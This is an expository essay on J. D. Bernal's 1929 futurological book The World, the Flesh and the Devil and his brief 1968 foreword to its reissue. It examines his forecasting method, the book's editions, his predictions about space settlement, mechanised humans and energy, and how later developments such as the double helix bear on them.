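# J. D. Bernal's later reflections on The World, the Flesh and the Devil

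## The 1929 essay and its reissue forty years later

John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish physicist and communist who spent his working life in England. In his twenties he wrote *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929), a short book about the distant future, in which he predicted that people would settle space, replace most of their bodies with machinery and perhaps divide into two species. Nearly forty years later, in November 1968, he wrote a two-page foreword for a new edition, identifying the parts he thought needed changing.

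Bernal was an X-ray crystallographer. A crystal scatters a beam of X-rays into a pattern of spots, from which a crystallographer can work out where the atoms sit. He began research under William Bragg in London in 1923, became Cambridge's first lecturer in structural crystallography in 1927, and in 1934, with Dorothy Hodgkin, took the first X-ray photographs of protein crystals kept wet in the liquid they had grown in. He became professor of physics at Birkbeck College, London, in 1937, and later worked on the structure of liquids and the origin of life. Many of his friends, students and collaborators won Nobel Prizes, but he never did. His daughter, the psychiatrist Jane Bernal, says this was partly because he would not stay in one field for long enough. Her paper *J.D. Bernal* (2001) draws on both her memories and his archive.

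Bernal joined the Communist Party of Great Britain in 1923, but his membership seems to have lapsed between 1927 and 1933, so he was probably not a member when the essay appeared in 1929. Hilary and Steven Rose, in *Red Scientist*, place its writing before and during his conversion to Marxism. His daughter Jane and her mother used to call him a "1920s Marxist", meaning someone whom the Russian Revolution had brought into the Party and who had read far more Freud than the recruits of the 1930s. The description suits the essay, which refers to both Soviet planning and the Freudian super-ego. After the war he gave much of his time to the World Peace Council and defended the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Jane says she cannot justify that defence. But his loyalty had limits by August 1968, when he refused to sign a statement backing the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia.

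The essay has six chapters and takes its title from the three enemies of the soul in Christian tradition, which Bernal turns into three obstacles to reason. The World is physical nature. He expects new materials, synthetic food and rockets, and then permanent homes in space called celestial globes, hollow spheres about ten miles across with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people in each. The Flesh is the human body, which he imagines replaced by mechanised man, a living brain in a case joined to artificial organs and senses. Several such brains might link up electrically into a compound mind with shared thoughts, feelings and memories. The Devil is the human desires and fears that could prevent all this. In the two closing chapters, "Synthesis" and "Possibility", Bernal combines his predictions and asks whether humanity will change as a whole or split into an altered and an unaltered kind,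 which he calls dimorphism.

### The forecasting method

In the first chapter, "The Future", Bernal asks how anyone could predict the future. He distinguishes the future people want from the one that will come regardless, and much of the chapter is about how to avoid confusing the two. One mistake is to fill the future with whatever the present lacks. Another, which he considers more insidious, is to assume that accidental features of one's own society are permanent features of the universe. Wishful thinking distorts forecasts of the near future most, because we still care about the people and events in it. We care less about the distant future, but even good prophets end up imagining an unchanging Utopia there, although the evidence points to faster and faster change.

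Bernal took his positive rule for prediction from geology. Charles Lyell had explained the history of the earth by forces that are still at work, and Bernal applied the same reasoning to the future, which he held was already contained in the present state of things and the forces now acting in it. A forecaster can use history only as a source of examples, since nobody has yet found its laws. He can learn from the physical sciences what the future has to be made from, but he also needs to know what people want. Desires are bad evidence about what will happen, but Bernal thought they were becoming its chief cause, even though people rarely get the change they wanted.

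Bernal's forecaster works in stages. For the immediate future, he extends tendencies he can already see. Beyond that, he asks what people will do with the knowledge they have, what further knowledge lies along the same lines, and what side effects will come from using it. Bernal stops there because, he writes, it is "clearly impossible to go further and include unimagined discovery". He grants that there is a considerable chance of some unpredictable discovery important enough to divert the whole course of development. He answers only that anyone deterred by this possibility will have to give up prediction altogether.

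Bernal makes this concession in the middle of a paragraph, but everything after it depends on it. The essay describes what might follow from the science of 1929 if nothing wholly new gets in the way. A later surprise could therefore ruin one of the forecasts without showing that Bernal had reasoned badly. The concession is also a little hard to reconcile with the last chapter, where he gives his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of coming about. He bases that figure on an analysis of causes at work in the present, without any calculation, and it's hard to see how he could have allowed for discoveries that by his own account nobody can foresee.

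Bernal thought that, even barring surprises, one could say fairly well where a single field was heading but not how fast it would get there, and the errors accumulate because the fields keep affecting one another. He therefore supposes that one field advances while everything else stands still, does the same for each of the others, and then combines the results. The three fields are the three struggles of his title. When he combines them, he checks that each line of development has reached the level the others need. Chemical control of life, for example, presupposes very advanced chemical apparatus. Sometimes one advance makes another pointless. If blood could drive animals' bodies directly, nobody would need a synthetic food industry.

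Bernal calls the separation arbitrary, and he can't always maintain it. In the chapter on the World, he addresses the objection that life inside a celestial globe would be extremely dull. He replies that the objection is valid if people have not changed, so he has to draw on later chapters and suppose that their interests have altered. His prediction about space therefore depends on a prediction about minds, which he considers the least predictable thing of all.

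### The editions

The book was out by February 1929, when the London *Daily Herald* announced it under the headline "NO MORE SEX!", according to the historian Patrick McCray's *Worldly Devils* (2015). The publisher was almost certainly Kegan Paul. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Bernal, J D* lists Kegan Paul, Trench, Trubner and Company, and Jane Bernal's reference list and a University of Porto catalogue record also give Kegan Paul. The bibliography at the back of the 1970 London edition lists George Routledge & Co. instead. It also lists several of Bernal's books from 1949 onwards under the joint name Routledge & Kegan Paul, so its compiler may have picked the wrong half of the later firm's name.

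The essay appeared in To-day and To-morrow, a series of about a hundred short speculative books that Kegan Paul published between 1923 and 1931. The SF Encyclopedia lists it as part of the series, and Routledge prints it complete in a modern anthology of the series, alongside J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus* and Bertrand Russell's *Icarus*. The text supports this. Bernal disagrees with Haldane by name, cites L. L. Whyte's *Archimedes*, another book in the series, and near the end imagines a world in which "the dreams of Daedalus and the doom of Icarus" both come true.

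The reissue appeared first in the United States, from Indiana University Press in 1969. Texas A&M University's library catalogue gives that year in square brackets, which usually means a cataloguer supplied it, but the Porto record gives it without brackets and dates the London edition to 1970. Jonathan Cape published the London edition in Cape Editions, a series of short books that also included works by Roland Barthes, Claude Lévi-Strauss, Fidel Castro and Julian Huxley.

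American readers very probably got the foreword too. The Cape edition heads it "Foreword to the Second Edition", and the Indiana printing is the one that libraries catalogue as the second edition. Verso's 2018 edition provides better evidence. Its catalogue record lists the "Foreword to the second edition" straight after a new introduction by the writer McKenzie Wark, and notes that Verso based the book on Indiana's second edition of 1969. Verso therefore kept the foreword, although its own page for the book mentions only Wark, and most likely took it from Indiana along with the rest.

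Cape's edition offers some evidence that the foreword had not already appeared in America. Its title page advertises "a new Foreword by the Author", and its copyright line for the foreword is dated 1970. This evidence is weak, since the foreword was new to British readers and a copyright line may follow the year of the British printing. Bernal also dated the text November 1968, which fits publication in 1969 somewhat better than in 1970.

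### The foreword

Bernal's foreword is about 360 words long and precedes an essay of sixty-four pages. He writes that this was his first book and that he has "a great attachment" to it because it holds the seeds of many ideas he later developed. He adds that it still seems to him to have "validity in its own right". Freeman Dyson, lecturing in 1972, thought this claim was modest and still held true.

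After that he roughly follows the order of the essay. Physics and technology come first and take up more than a third of the text, with atomic energy, rockets, lasers and computers. He mentions the double helix structure of DNA where he might have commented on the Flesh. A few sentences follow on the Devil, and a few more on what he calls the "synthetic chapters", the two that combine the predictions. He says nothing about the forecasting method. Several of the items he lists, including atomic fission and the double helix, were discovered after 1929, and it would be good to know whether he counted any of them as the kind of surprise he had ruled out of his forecasts.

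Bernal seems to have written the foreword quickly, or at least without checking the book. He places the material World in "the first chapter", when it is the second, unless he was counting only the three chapters named after the three enemies. The tone is mild and personal. He qualifies his judgment of the book's validity with "seems to me" and his praise for the double helix with "in my opinion", but he states most of his other judgments flatly, including that the closing chapters need the most alteration. He writes that he "cannot say" where revised closing chapters might lead. The foreword has none of the anger of the political pieces he was writing in 1967 and 1968 about famine and the rich countries' indifference to it.

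Bernal closes the foreword by admitting that he has only touched on some of the main developments that anyone looking into the future would now have to take into account. He did not offer the foreword as a full review of the essay, so his silence on a prediction is not evidence of whether he still held it.

Bernal's poor health may largely explain why the foreword is only two pages long. Jane Bernal describes how by 1968, after two strokes, he was in a wheelchair and typing laboriously with two fingers. He stopped writing that year. But he still wrote two drafts of an article on Czechoslovakia after the August invasion, so he could manage more than two pages when a subject felt urgent to him, and forewords are often short.

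### "Science fiction"

In the same paper, Jane Bernal writes that her father used to refer to the 1929 essay as science fiction, which seems at odds with the foreword. She doesn't say when or to whom. She was born in 1953, so if she heard it herself, the remark probably dates from the late 1950s or the 1960s, fairly close to the foreword. She mentions it while describing his habit of imagining where current knowledge might lead, then says that he did believe scientists would be able to establish how life began. The contrast is hers, but it suggests that he saw the origin of life as a problem his colleagues would solve and the essay as more speculative.

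In the foreword to the reissue, Bernal calls the book an "essay in prediction" and notes where events moved faster than he had expected and which chapters need the most alteration. He had also quoted odds in 1929. This is in some tension with reading the book as fiction, which people don't usually correct in that way.

But he had also warned in 1929 that his account of mechanised man "must be taken rather as a fable", because surgery and biochemistry were too young for him to say exactly how the human body would change. Calling the book science fiction thirty years later was therefore not much of a retreat. By then, science fiction had also taken up its ideas. Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the essay in the preface to his 1937 novel *Star Maker*, and the SF Encyclopedia credits it with supplying ideas to science fiction writers for decades, including some who had never heard of it. The phrase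 is also weak evidence of Bernal's view of the book, since it may have been a joke. Jane Bernal remembers him as always ready to laugh at himself.

Bernal's two remarks, that the book was science fiction and that it is valid "in its own right", seem compatible as long as "validity" does not mean accuracy. He first values the book for what grew out of it, then adds that it is valid apart from that. He doesn't specify whether he means valid as a forecast or as a way of thinking about the future, and a work of science fiction could easily be the second. The remarks would conflict if he had meant to repeat the even odds of 1929, but nothing in the foreword suggests that he did.

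## Energy, space travel and computers

Bernal was most confident of his predictions in the chapter called "The World". He wrote that prediction there was, at least to begin with, "almost a business of mathematics", because engineers had hardly begun to apply the physics of the previous twenty-five years and he could see roughly what they would do with it. Industry still relied on nineteenth-century discoveries, which had replaced muscle with steam and electricity. He expected far more from quantum theory, which dealt with the nature of matter itself.

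### Materials, food and power

Bernal began with materials, the subject closest to his own work. Chemists knew all the kinds of atom and were learning what forces bind them, so he expected them soon to design substances molecule by molecule instead of modifying stone, metal or wood. The geochemist Victor Goldschmidt in Oslo had already copied the structures of existing substances using different atoms, making new ones that were harder, softer or easier to melt. X-ray analysis was revealing the structures of fibres, rubber and muscle. Bernal thought synthesis would follow, and that for every place where chemists could imitate nature, they would improve on it in ten. He expected the age of metals, with its mines and furnaces, to end before very long, and light, elastic fabrics to replace metal.

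Bernal predicted that factories would make food, first by biochemical and later by purely chemical means. He considered texture, the main failing of substitute foods until then, and predicted that cookery would finally rank among the arts. He set engineers two problems in supplying power, which were how to send energy efficiently by radio and how to use sunlight directly. He did not estimate how much energy the world would have, or when.

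### Rockets and sails

A rocket moves by throwing matter out behind it, and the faster the matter leaves, the less the rocket has to carry. Bernal thought hot gas was wasteful because its molecules fly in all directions and only their average motion along the line of flight helps propel the rocket. He wanted something like Maxwell's demon, James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary gatekeeper that sorts molecules by speed, to release only fast molecules heading backwards.

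Bernal also worried about the quantity of gas a rocket would need. A large one would need a mass of gas comparable to its own weight just to get moving, and he found it hard to imagine how it could carry enough to keep going. He thought sending it power by radio would remove half the difficulty. The exhaust might eventually be a stream of positively charged particles driven by a high voltage, which is the principle of an ion engine. He also wondered whether a Professor Japolsky had already solved the problem with "magneto-fugal waves", magnetic vortex rings that supposedly crossed space without spreading out, but nothing came of them.

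Bernal thought that once a ship had escaped the earth's gravity, the rest would follow very fast. Landing would be much harder than leaving because it requires fine control of acceleration. The first travellers would therefore explore without landing, and if they came home at all, they would abandon the ship and descend by parachute. If solar power was not ready by then, a ship could use metal wings covering acres to sail on the pressure of sunlight. It might travel out as far as Neptune's orbit, tack back towards the sun and spread full sail again as it rushed past.

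### The celestial globe

Bernal thought the main attraction of space travel was energy, and that most people who had considered the subject had missed this, thinking instead of visits to other planets. The earth catches about one two-billionth of the sun's energy, and people living away from the earth could use some of the rest. He expected settlement to begin for a more practical reason, which was that ships would need somewhere in space to refit if landing was dangerous. The repair bases would attract navigators, then scientists, and finally anyone dissatisfied with life on earth.

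The builders start with an asteroid about a hundred yards across. They attach it to a ship, hollow it out and make a first shell from the rubble. They then rework the shell in better materials, making it thinner and wider until the globe is about ten miles across. Only a small part of the material comes from the earth, and the rest from asteroids, moons or the rings of Saturn.

Bernal compares the finished globe to an enormously complicated single-celled plant, because it feeds on light through its skin. The skin is hard, thin and transparent. Just beneath it, either a network of vessels carries a chlorophyll-like fluid that turns carbon dioxide back into carbohydrate, or an electrical device absorbs the light, probably using vast wings. The circulation under the skin also radiates away surplus heat. Stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon or hydrocarbons, perhaps a quarter of a mile thick,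 lie below that, followed by the machinery that regulates the air, makes the food and recycles all the waste. People live weightlessly in the hollow centre and move around using short wings.

His few figures for this interior are roughly right. He claims that a space eight miles across has as much room as a countryside 150 miles square with fifty feet of air above it. A sphere of that size holds about 268 cubic miles, enough to cover some 28,000 square miles to a depth of fifty feet, compared with 22,500 for his countryside. Twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants would have roughly a square mile each. They would also have ample power, since a globe ten miles across at the earth's distance from the sun intercepts about 280 gigawatts of sunlight, or around ten megawatts per person. Bernal doesn't explain why so few people should live there. He may have had a small city in mind, as he cites ancient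 Athens to show that a small place can have a rich culture.

Meteorites would be the worst danger. The globe could dodge the large ones or fire projectiles at them. Its shell would have to be strong enough to stop the small ones, and would repair superficial damage by itself. The inhabitants would need hardly more government than the guests of a modern hotel. The globes would also reproduce, most probably by building a new globe against the outside of the old one until the new globe could function independently.

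As the colonies multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and asteroids until one left the solar system. Even at close to the speed of light, Bernal expected such voyages to last hundreds or thousands of years, so only the crew's remote descendants would arrive. Humanity would eventually turn the stars into efficient heat engines instead of letting their energy go to waste. He guessed that good management could make the universe last many millions of millions of times longer before it ran down. The SF Encyclopedia links these ideas to two that later became standard in science fiction, the generation starship and the Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its light.

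### Atomic energy and oil

In the foreword, Bernal reminds readers that he wrote the essay before the discovery of atomic fission, the source of both the bomb and atomic power, and before nuclear fusion, with its "still-distant prospect of unlimited power". He writes that increases in energy supply had "far exceeded my predictions, hopeful though they were".

Bernal's admission that energy had increased beyond his predictions is slightly odd, since the essay predicts no amounts. He had predicted that energy would come from sunlight and be transmitted by radio, but neither had produced the increase. Because he has just been describing the atomic age, a reader would naturally credit atomic energy.

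Bernal had given a different explanation five years earlier in *Need there be Need?* (1963), a pamphlet for the group Science for Peace. He argued there that atomic energy had arrived twenty or thirty years too soon. Military preparations had used nearly all of it, apart from a very small number of civil power stations, most of them in Britain. Geologists had also learned to find far more oil and gas, and he put the world's oil at probably a hundred times the estimate of twenty years before. Unless he had changed his view by 1968, most of the increase he had in mind that year was probably oil and gas. Unlike fission, a larger supply of these familiar fuels could not count as one of the unimagined discoveries that he had left out of his forecasts in 1929.

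In the pamphlet, Bernal returns to several of his 1929 predictions as remedies for hunger and poverty. He writes that with enough power, countries could pump or desalinate water and farm their deserts. Bacteria fed on crude oil might yield millions of tons of protein, and factories could make unlimited plastics from air and water. But he no longer writes as if metals were falling out of use. He points out that more than a quarter of the globe is iron and that anyone with electricity can reduce the ore.

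Bernal also sees a limit on energy use that he had not applied to the earth in 1929. All the power people use ends up as heat, and he thinks consumption is tending to double every five years, which would multiply it about a million times in a century. The earth would then need a radiator like the one under the skin of the celestial globe. Without one, the ice of Greenland and the Antarctic would melt and flood most of England. In 1929 he had recommended leaving the planet to use more of the sun's energy, but here he only warns that consuming too much is unsafe.

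### The space age

The foreword's one clear claim of success concerns rockets. Bernal writes that space navigation was a possibility "referred to in the book and now a reality". He dated the foreword November 1968, eleven years after the first Sputnik and seven after Yuri Gagarin's flight. Robot probes had reached the Moon, Venus and Mars, but nobody had travelled beyond earth orbit. Apollo 8 took three men round the Moon that December, and Apollo 11 landed two in July 1969. The Cape edition appeared in 1970, after a second landing, so its readers may have taken "reality" to mean more than Bernal could have meant.

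Some smaller predictions in the 1929 chapter also came true. Gagarin left his capsule on the way down and landed by parachute. A month after the date on the foreword, Apollo 8's crew explored without landing, as Bernal had said the first travellers would. Satellites had been drawing power from solar cells since 1958. But Bernal had been too pessimistic about fuel. Rockets reached orbit without radio power or charged particles, by burning chemical fuel in stages and dropping the empty tanks. Propellant made up about nine-tenths of a Saturn V's mass on the launch pad.

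Bernal doesn't mention the celestial globes or settlement beyond the solar system in the foreword. This is probably partly because the physical developments he lists had all already happened, except for fusion power, and in November 1968 nobody had put even a small space station into orbit. The Soviet Union launched the first, Salyut 1, in April 1971, five months before Bernal died.

### Lasers and computers

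Bernal adds "two more triumphs in the field of physics", the laser and the electronic computer. He names the laser, which dates from 1960 and produces a narrow, intense beam of light, without discussing it. Of the computer he says only that it is used in "all guidance and communications systems". He doesn't connect this to the problem of landing, though a guidance computer can supply the fine control of acceleration that he had thought so difficult in 1929.

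He also writes nothing about machines that think. Bernal had much more to say about computers in the 1963 pamphlet, where he calls them "substitutes for intelligence", by which he means the dullest part of intelligence, and ranks them well above atomic energy in importance. They would take over accounts, administration and typing, and free factory workers from minding machines. He argues that once there were steam engines it was wrong to put a man on a treadmill, and that it was now equally wrong to sit him at a desk adding up figures. His example is LEO, a computer owned by the caterers J. Lyons & Co. In half its working time, LEO worked out the wages of all the company's employees and kept track of the Swiss rolls in all its shops. Lyons sold the other half to scientists.

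Bernal also compares the computer with the brain. He estimates that a person has about a hundred thoughts a second, and that a computer taking a hundred-millionth of a second per step completes about a million steps during each thought. The computer can therefore examine many more possibilities. But he writes that the brain is far more complicated, has a much better memory and can do many things beyond any machine "we can think of today".

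The 1929 essay has no independent thinking machine either. Its machines sense, move, manufacture and regulate the global climate, but human brains do the thinking. It comes closest at the end of "The Flesh", where Bernal imagines manufactured living material taking over memory and reflexes, and a synthetic device replacing a brain cell without interrupting consciousness. Even these are parts of a mind that began as human. Bernal had therefore not predicted the computer, and in the foreword he doesn't claim that he had.

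### How far ahead he looked

Between the essay and the foreword, Bernal published a longer work on the future, *World Without War*, which appeared in 1958 and was revised in 1961. Bernal (1958) wanted it "to bring together the dark and the bright side" of the power that science had given humanity, namely the hydrogen bomb and the start of a new industrial revolution. Its chapters cover nuclear warfare, industry, food and population, education, and the economics of a world in transition.

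Neuer Weg (1960), a journal of East Germany's ruling party, strongly approved of the book's politics and summarised its case for disarmament. According to the review, the book argued that governments could lend poorer countries the money they were spending on arms, and that these countries' need for machinery and goods was so great that nobody in the richer countries would lose work.

*World Without War* has a chapter called "The Time-table of Transformation", followed by one called "The Limits of the Foreseeable Future". In 1929 Bernal had given no timetable and said that nobody could predict the rate of development even in a single field. The titles suggest that he now wanted to date the changes and to say where forecasting should stop.

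The time spans in the 1963 pamphlet are short. Bernal thought that idle car and tractor factories could produce enough machinery in one year to double food production in the rest of the world, and that a fertiliser factory would take two years to deliver. Short spans suited his argument for action on hunger, and they are no evidence that he had given up the longer view. But the obstacle he describes is now a lack of will rather than physics, since he writes that the means and the knowledge already exist. In 1929 he wrote that permanent plenty "awaits the arrival of permanent peace", then supposed that humanity had more or less achieved this so that he could ask what would come next, whereas in the later works he was trying to bring it about.

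## The human body and the double helix

Bernal thought that people had much further to go in altering themselves than in altering their surroundings. They had worked on their surroundings for thousands of years, but had begun to understand how their own bodies work only about fifty years earlier. Evolution was still changing the species, but so slowly that a forecaster could ignore it. Eugenics and public health might eventually produce beautiful people who lived to a hundred and twenty, but these people would still belong to the same species. In "The Flesh", Bernal asked how people might change the species itself.

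### Heredity or surgery

Haldane favoured altering the germ plasm, as biologists then called the hereditary material. Bernal allowed that this might give humanity as much variety as breeders had given dogs and goldfish, and perhaps produce new species. But he thought it was bound to be slow and could never go beyond the limits of "flesh and blood". He also called the germ plasm "a very inaccessible unit". Biologists would have to isolate it before they could do much with it, which would already require surgery.

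Bernal preferred to rebuild the living body directly, and argued that people had started doing so long ago. The first ape-like ancestor to use a stone was temporarily adding a foreign object to its body. Clothes and spectacles were more lasting, but nearly all such additions stayed outside the skin. The decisive step would be to build foreign parts into living tissue. Evolution can only adapt existing organs to new functions. Bernal's example was the part of a fish's gut that became a swimming bladder and then a lung. Surgeons and biochemists could use that method too, but they would not be limited to it.

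Bernal argued for rebuilding the body on grounds of efficiency. He thought machines had taken over most of the work of the limbs, leaving them "mere parasites" in a civilised worker. He claimed that they used nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food, and he described their need for exercise as a kind of blackmail. The figure is far too high for someone at a desk, since the brain alone uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy. Bernal also thought the worker needed more senses, more hands and a better-organised brain to cope with an increasingly complicated world.

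### The brain in a cylinder

Bernal's account of mechanised man, which he called a fable, begins with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck or wears out his body and must give up either his body or his life. He gives up his body and keeps his brain alive with a supply of fresh blood. Bernal wrote that someone had already done this with a dog, probably meaning the Soviet physiologist Sergei Brukhonenko, who used a pump to keep a dog's severed head alive in the 1920s. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons permanently attach its nerves to apparatus that sends and receives electrical messages.

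Bernal admitted that this example might be far-fetched and suggested a more gradual route. The body has spare nerves, and surgeons could connect some of them to a small organ for detecting radio, eyes for infra-red and X-rays, or ears for ultrasound. People might retrain the nerves that register heat, cold and pain, and use some of the pain nerves to report faults in the machinery. People already had more machines to control than two hands and two feet could manage, and working them by will alone would be much simpler.

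Once the operation became routine, a person would begin life in a factory that grew babies outside the womb, an idea Bernal took from Haldane. The person would then spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body. Bernal called this the larval stage and suggested filling it with dancing, poetry and love-making. In a rather unpleasant chrysalis stage, surgeons would then graft on the new organs, and afterwards the person would learn to use them.

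The finished mechanised man is a brain in a short cylinder, probably of some rigid fibrous material. The brain lies in circulating fluid at a constant temperature. An artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside the case supply its blood, though living organs might make up much of this apparatus. The eyes look into an optical box that gives them a choice of periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Arms built like a crustacean's limbs range from delicate manipulators to powerful levers, and repair organs let the brain maintain the rest. Much of the other equipment would be remote and shared, so several people could use the same eye or hand in turn, and most brains would have little reason to move.

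Bernal considered the objection that this surgery is unnecessary because responsive machines outside an unaltered body could give people the same control. He conceded that the first transformed men might perform worse than healthy ones, though they would be better off than dead. That is a good answer for the dying physiologist, but for everyone else he relied on the claim that the inherited body and mind must "sooner or later" become the limit on human development. He didn't say where the limit lay or why external machines could not keep raising it.

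### The compound mind

If surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, then by the same principle they can join it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or radio. Bernal expected that people would first use such links to exchange thoughts more efficiently when working together. The links would gradually become permanent, until two or more brains functioned as one organism. Each brain would keep some individuality, because the connections within it would be denser than those between brains.

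Bernal thought the compound mind would remove two limits on human life, isolation and death. Its members would feel one another's feelings and share their memories. A single mechanised brain might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, but a compound mind could continue indefinitely by replacing its members as they died. Each member would pass nearly all its memories and feelings to the common stock before dying. Bernal anticipated the complaint that this only cheats death, and replied that the individual would feel more fully part of the whole than the most fanatical member of a religious sect. This explains why a member might not mind dying, but it doesn't show that he would survive.

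The brains would then specialise and form a hierarchy, with some looking after the others and some handling the senses. Their combined mind might slow its sense of time until it saw geological change as movement, or speed it up until it could separate the fastest vibrations. It would send instruments, which Bernal called angels, into the interiors of stars and living cells.

Bernal then argued that making artificial life would be only a preliminary, because people would want to improve on it and would have a thousand materials for every one that nature had used. The improved material would take over the lower functions of the brain, which would spread out into separate groups of cells, each accessible for repair. Bernal stated without argument that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness. If he was right, people could repeat the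 replacement until nothing organic remained. The original human line would dwindle and effectively disappear, perhaps surviving as "some curious relic". In the end, consciousness might vanish too, in a humanity that had become atoms communicating across space by radiation, or had even become light.

### The double helix in the foreword

Bernal mentions the World and the Devil in the foreword, but never the Flesh. He neither repeats nor withdraws his ideas about mechanised man, the compound mind or the synthetic brain. After discussing the laser and the computer, he turns to the double helix, the structure of DNA found in 1953, whose two paired strands can each serve as a pattern for copying the other. He calls it the greatest discovery in all modern science. He writes that it explains the basis of life "in physical, quantum terms" and that, although others may enlarge or restate it, it is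 unlikely to be "radically altered".

The order of the foreword gives some support to the idea that Bernal's interest had moved from machinery to molecular biology, since the double helix comes where a reader of the essay would expect the Flesh. But the sentence on the double helix begins with "Yet" and follows his description of two triumphs in physics, so he may only have been ranking discoveries.

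When Bernal wrote the foreword, he could have cited real examples for the Flesh, as he cited rockets for the World. Surgeons had used heart-lung machines since 1953 and implanted pacemakers since 1958, and Christiaan Barnard had transplanted a human heart in December 1967. In Britain that same year, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin had fitted a blind woman with radio receivers wired to electrodes on her brain, which made her see spots of light. Bernal may have kept quiet about the celestial globes because nobody had built anything like one, but that doesn't explain his silence about mechanised man. He was probably not thinking much about the idea at the time, but the foreword is so short and selective that the omission doesn't prove he had given it up.

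The discovery of the double helix also left most of Bernal's 1929 case for surgery intact. It made the germ plasm much easier to understand, but in 1968 nobody could yet cut and join DNA at will. Altering heredity would still have been slow, and the result would still have been flesh and blood. Bernal does not mention using the discovery to change people in the foreword.

One report suggests that Bernal still cared about the purpose of the chapter. In *The Origin of Life*, a hostile review of Bernal's 1967 book of the same name for a Christian journal, R. E. D. Clark (1968) reports that death troubled Bernal a little, and that Bernal thought people might before very long learn how not to grow old. This is Clark's mocking paraphrase, and it mentions no method, but a longer life was the first thing the physiologist in the fable gained from his operation.

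### From proteins to DNA

Bernal was interested in the chemistry of life long before he wrote the foreword. In 1929 he already expected proteins to have a structure like that of fibres but more complicated. He and Hodgkin ended their 1934 paper on pepsin, one of the classics chosen in *Golden oldies*, by announcing that crystallographers could now examine the structure of all crystalline proteins.

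Two years later Max Perutz arrived in Cambridge from Vienna and asked Bernal how to solve the secret of life. *Protein crystallography and drug discovery* gives Bernal's answer as Perutz remembered it: "The secret of life lies in the structure of proteins". Bernal added that X-ray crystallography was the only way to find it. Perutz published this in 1997, some sixty years later, so the wording may not be exact, but the idea was common. Biologists in 1937 generally thought that genes were proteins, according to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, so someone who worked out the structure of proteins could expect to explain heredity as well. Perutz took up haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and needed twenty-two years to solve its structure. Meanwhile, in 1944, Oswald Avery's group in New York showed that DNA could carry hereditary traits.

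Bernal did not discover the double helix, though he later ranked it above all other discoveries. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1966, thought that Bernal and his Cambridge colleagues had underestimated how hard the structural problems were, and had left them to "a more single-minded generation". Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray photographs had been crucial evidence for the double helix, joined Bernal's department at Birkbeck in 1953 and worked there on viruses. In the foreword, Bernal names nobody and claims no share of the credit.

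Bernal (1967) set out his later view in *The Origin of Life*, which reprints pioneering essays on the subject by the Russian biochemist Alexander Oparin (1924) and by Haldane (1929), along with his own comments. In *Comments on Oparin's Paper on the Origin of Life*, he identifies self-reproduction as the key to molecular biology and notes that nobody in 1924 could have known this. In *Comments on Haldane's Paper on the Origin of Life*, he credits Haldane with almost establishing the gene as a material object, without "any suspicion of the role of DNA". Bernal had defended Lysenko, but he accepts genetics here with no apparent unease.

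But Bernal still gave proteins a role alongside DNA. Living things need enzymes, which are proteins, to do their chemical work, and nucleic acids such as DNA to carry the instructions for making the enzymes. It is hard to see how either could have started without the other. Clark complains that Bernal apologises for being vague and offers no clear solution. Clark also reports that Bernal still admired Friedrich Engels for his intuition that life is the "mode of motion of albumens", an old word for proteins. The puzzle probably explains why Bernal claims in the foreword only that the double helix gives "some idea" of how life began.

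He seems to have ranked it so high partly for philosophical reasons. In *Life, DNA and the model*, Bud (2011) argues that people at the time saw the double helix as a blow in a long dispute over whether life is purely material. He places Bernal, Perutz and Perutz's pupil Francis Crick on the materialist side, and religious writers including C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien on the other. Bernal's emphasis on "physical" terms in the foreword fits this account well.

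The verdict was also common in 1968, when James Watson published *The Double Helix*, his memoir of the discovery. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books, refused to argue with anyone who denied that the DNA discoveries were the century's greatest scientific achievement. Frederick Griffith had found in 1928 that dead bacteria could pass a hereditary trait to living ones, and Medawar thought this revealed a field of research that nobody had known existed, whereas Watson and Crick filled a known gap, since X-ray photographs had already shown that DNA had a regular structure. On this view, Griffith's result was nearer to the "unimagined discovery" that Bernal had left out of his forecasts, though it appeared a year before his essay.

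Bernal's comments on Oparin also suggest how he thought about reprinting early work. He described Oparin's 1924 paper as a young man's fresh approach to an old problem, though clearly defective and inaccurate. Later research had corrected it, often by reversing its conclusions. He still thought it deserved to appear in its original form because it raised good questions and started a programme of research. A year later he introduced his own youthful book in a similar way.

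### Dyson's lecture

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave the third Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck in May 1972, eight months after Bernal's death. He said that astonishingly little in the 1929 essay had proved wrong or irrelevant. This was generous, since metals were still in use and no factories ran on power sent by radio, contrary to the essay's predictions. Most of the bolder predictions, including nearly everything in "The Flesh", had no date, so they could not yet have been proved wrong.

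Dyson also thought the Moon landings made surprisingly little difference to Bernal's case. Bernal had foreseen cheap emigration on a huge scale, which the Apollo rockets could never provide. Dyson compared them to the airship R101, which was large, beautiful, expensive and fragile, and had little to do with the later success of the Boeing 747. In principle, putting a person into space need not take more energy than flying them from New York to London. To achieve that, engineers would need much better hypersonic aircraft and enough passengers to bring down the cost. Dyson expected reasonable fares within about fifty years, but admitted that his grounds were not much firmer than Bernal's in 1929. Fifty years later, only about six hundred people had been in orbit.

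Dyson considered molecular biology the decisive change since 1929. He quoted Bernal's praise of the double helix, then discussed the practical uses that Bernal had left out. One was "genetic surgery", in which a computer would read the DNA of a sperm or egg and pick out harmful genes for a technician to replace. The French biologist Jacques Monod had dismissed such hopes as an illusion. Dyson disagreed, but he thought there were strong arguments for waiting a hundred years, because human genes interact in complicated ways.

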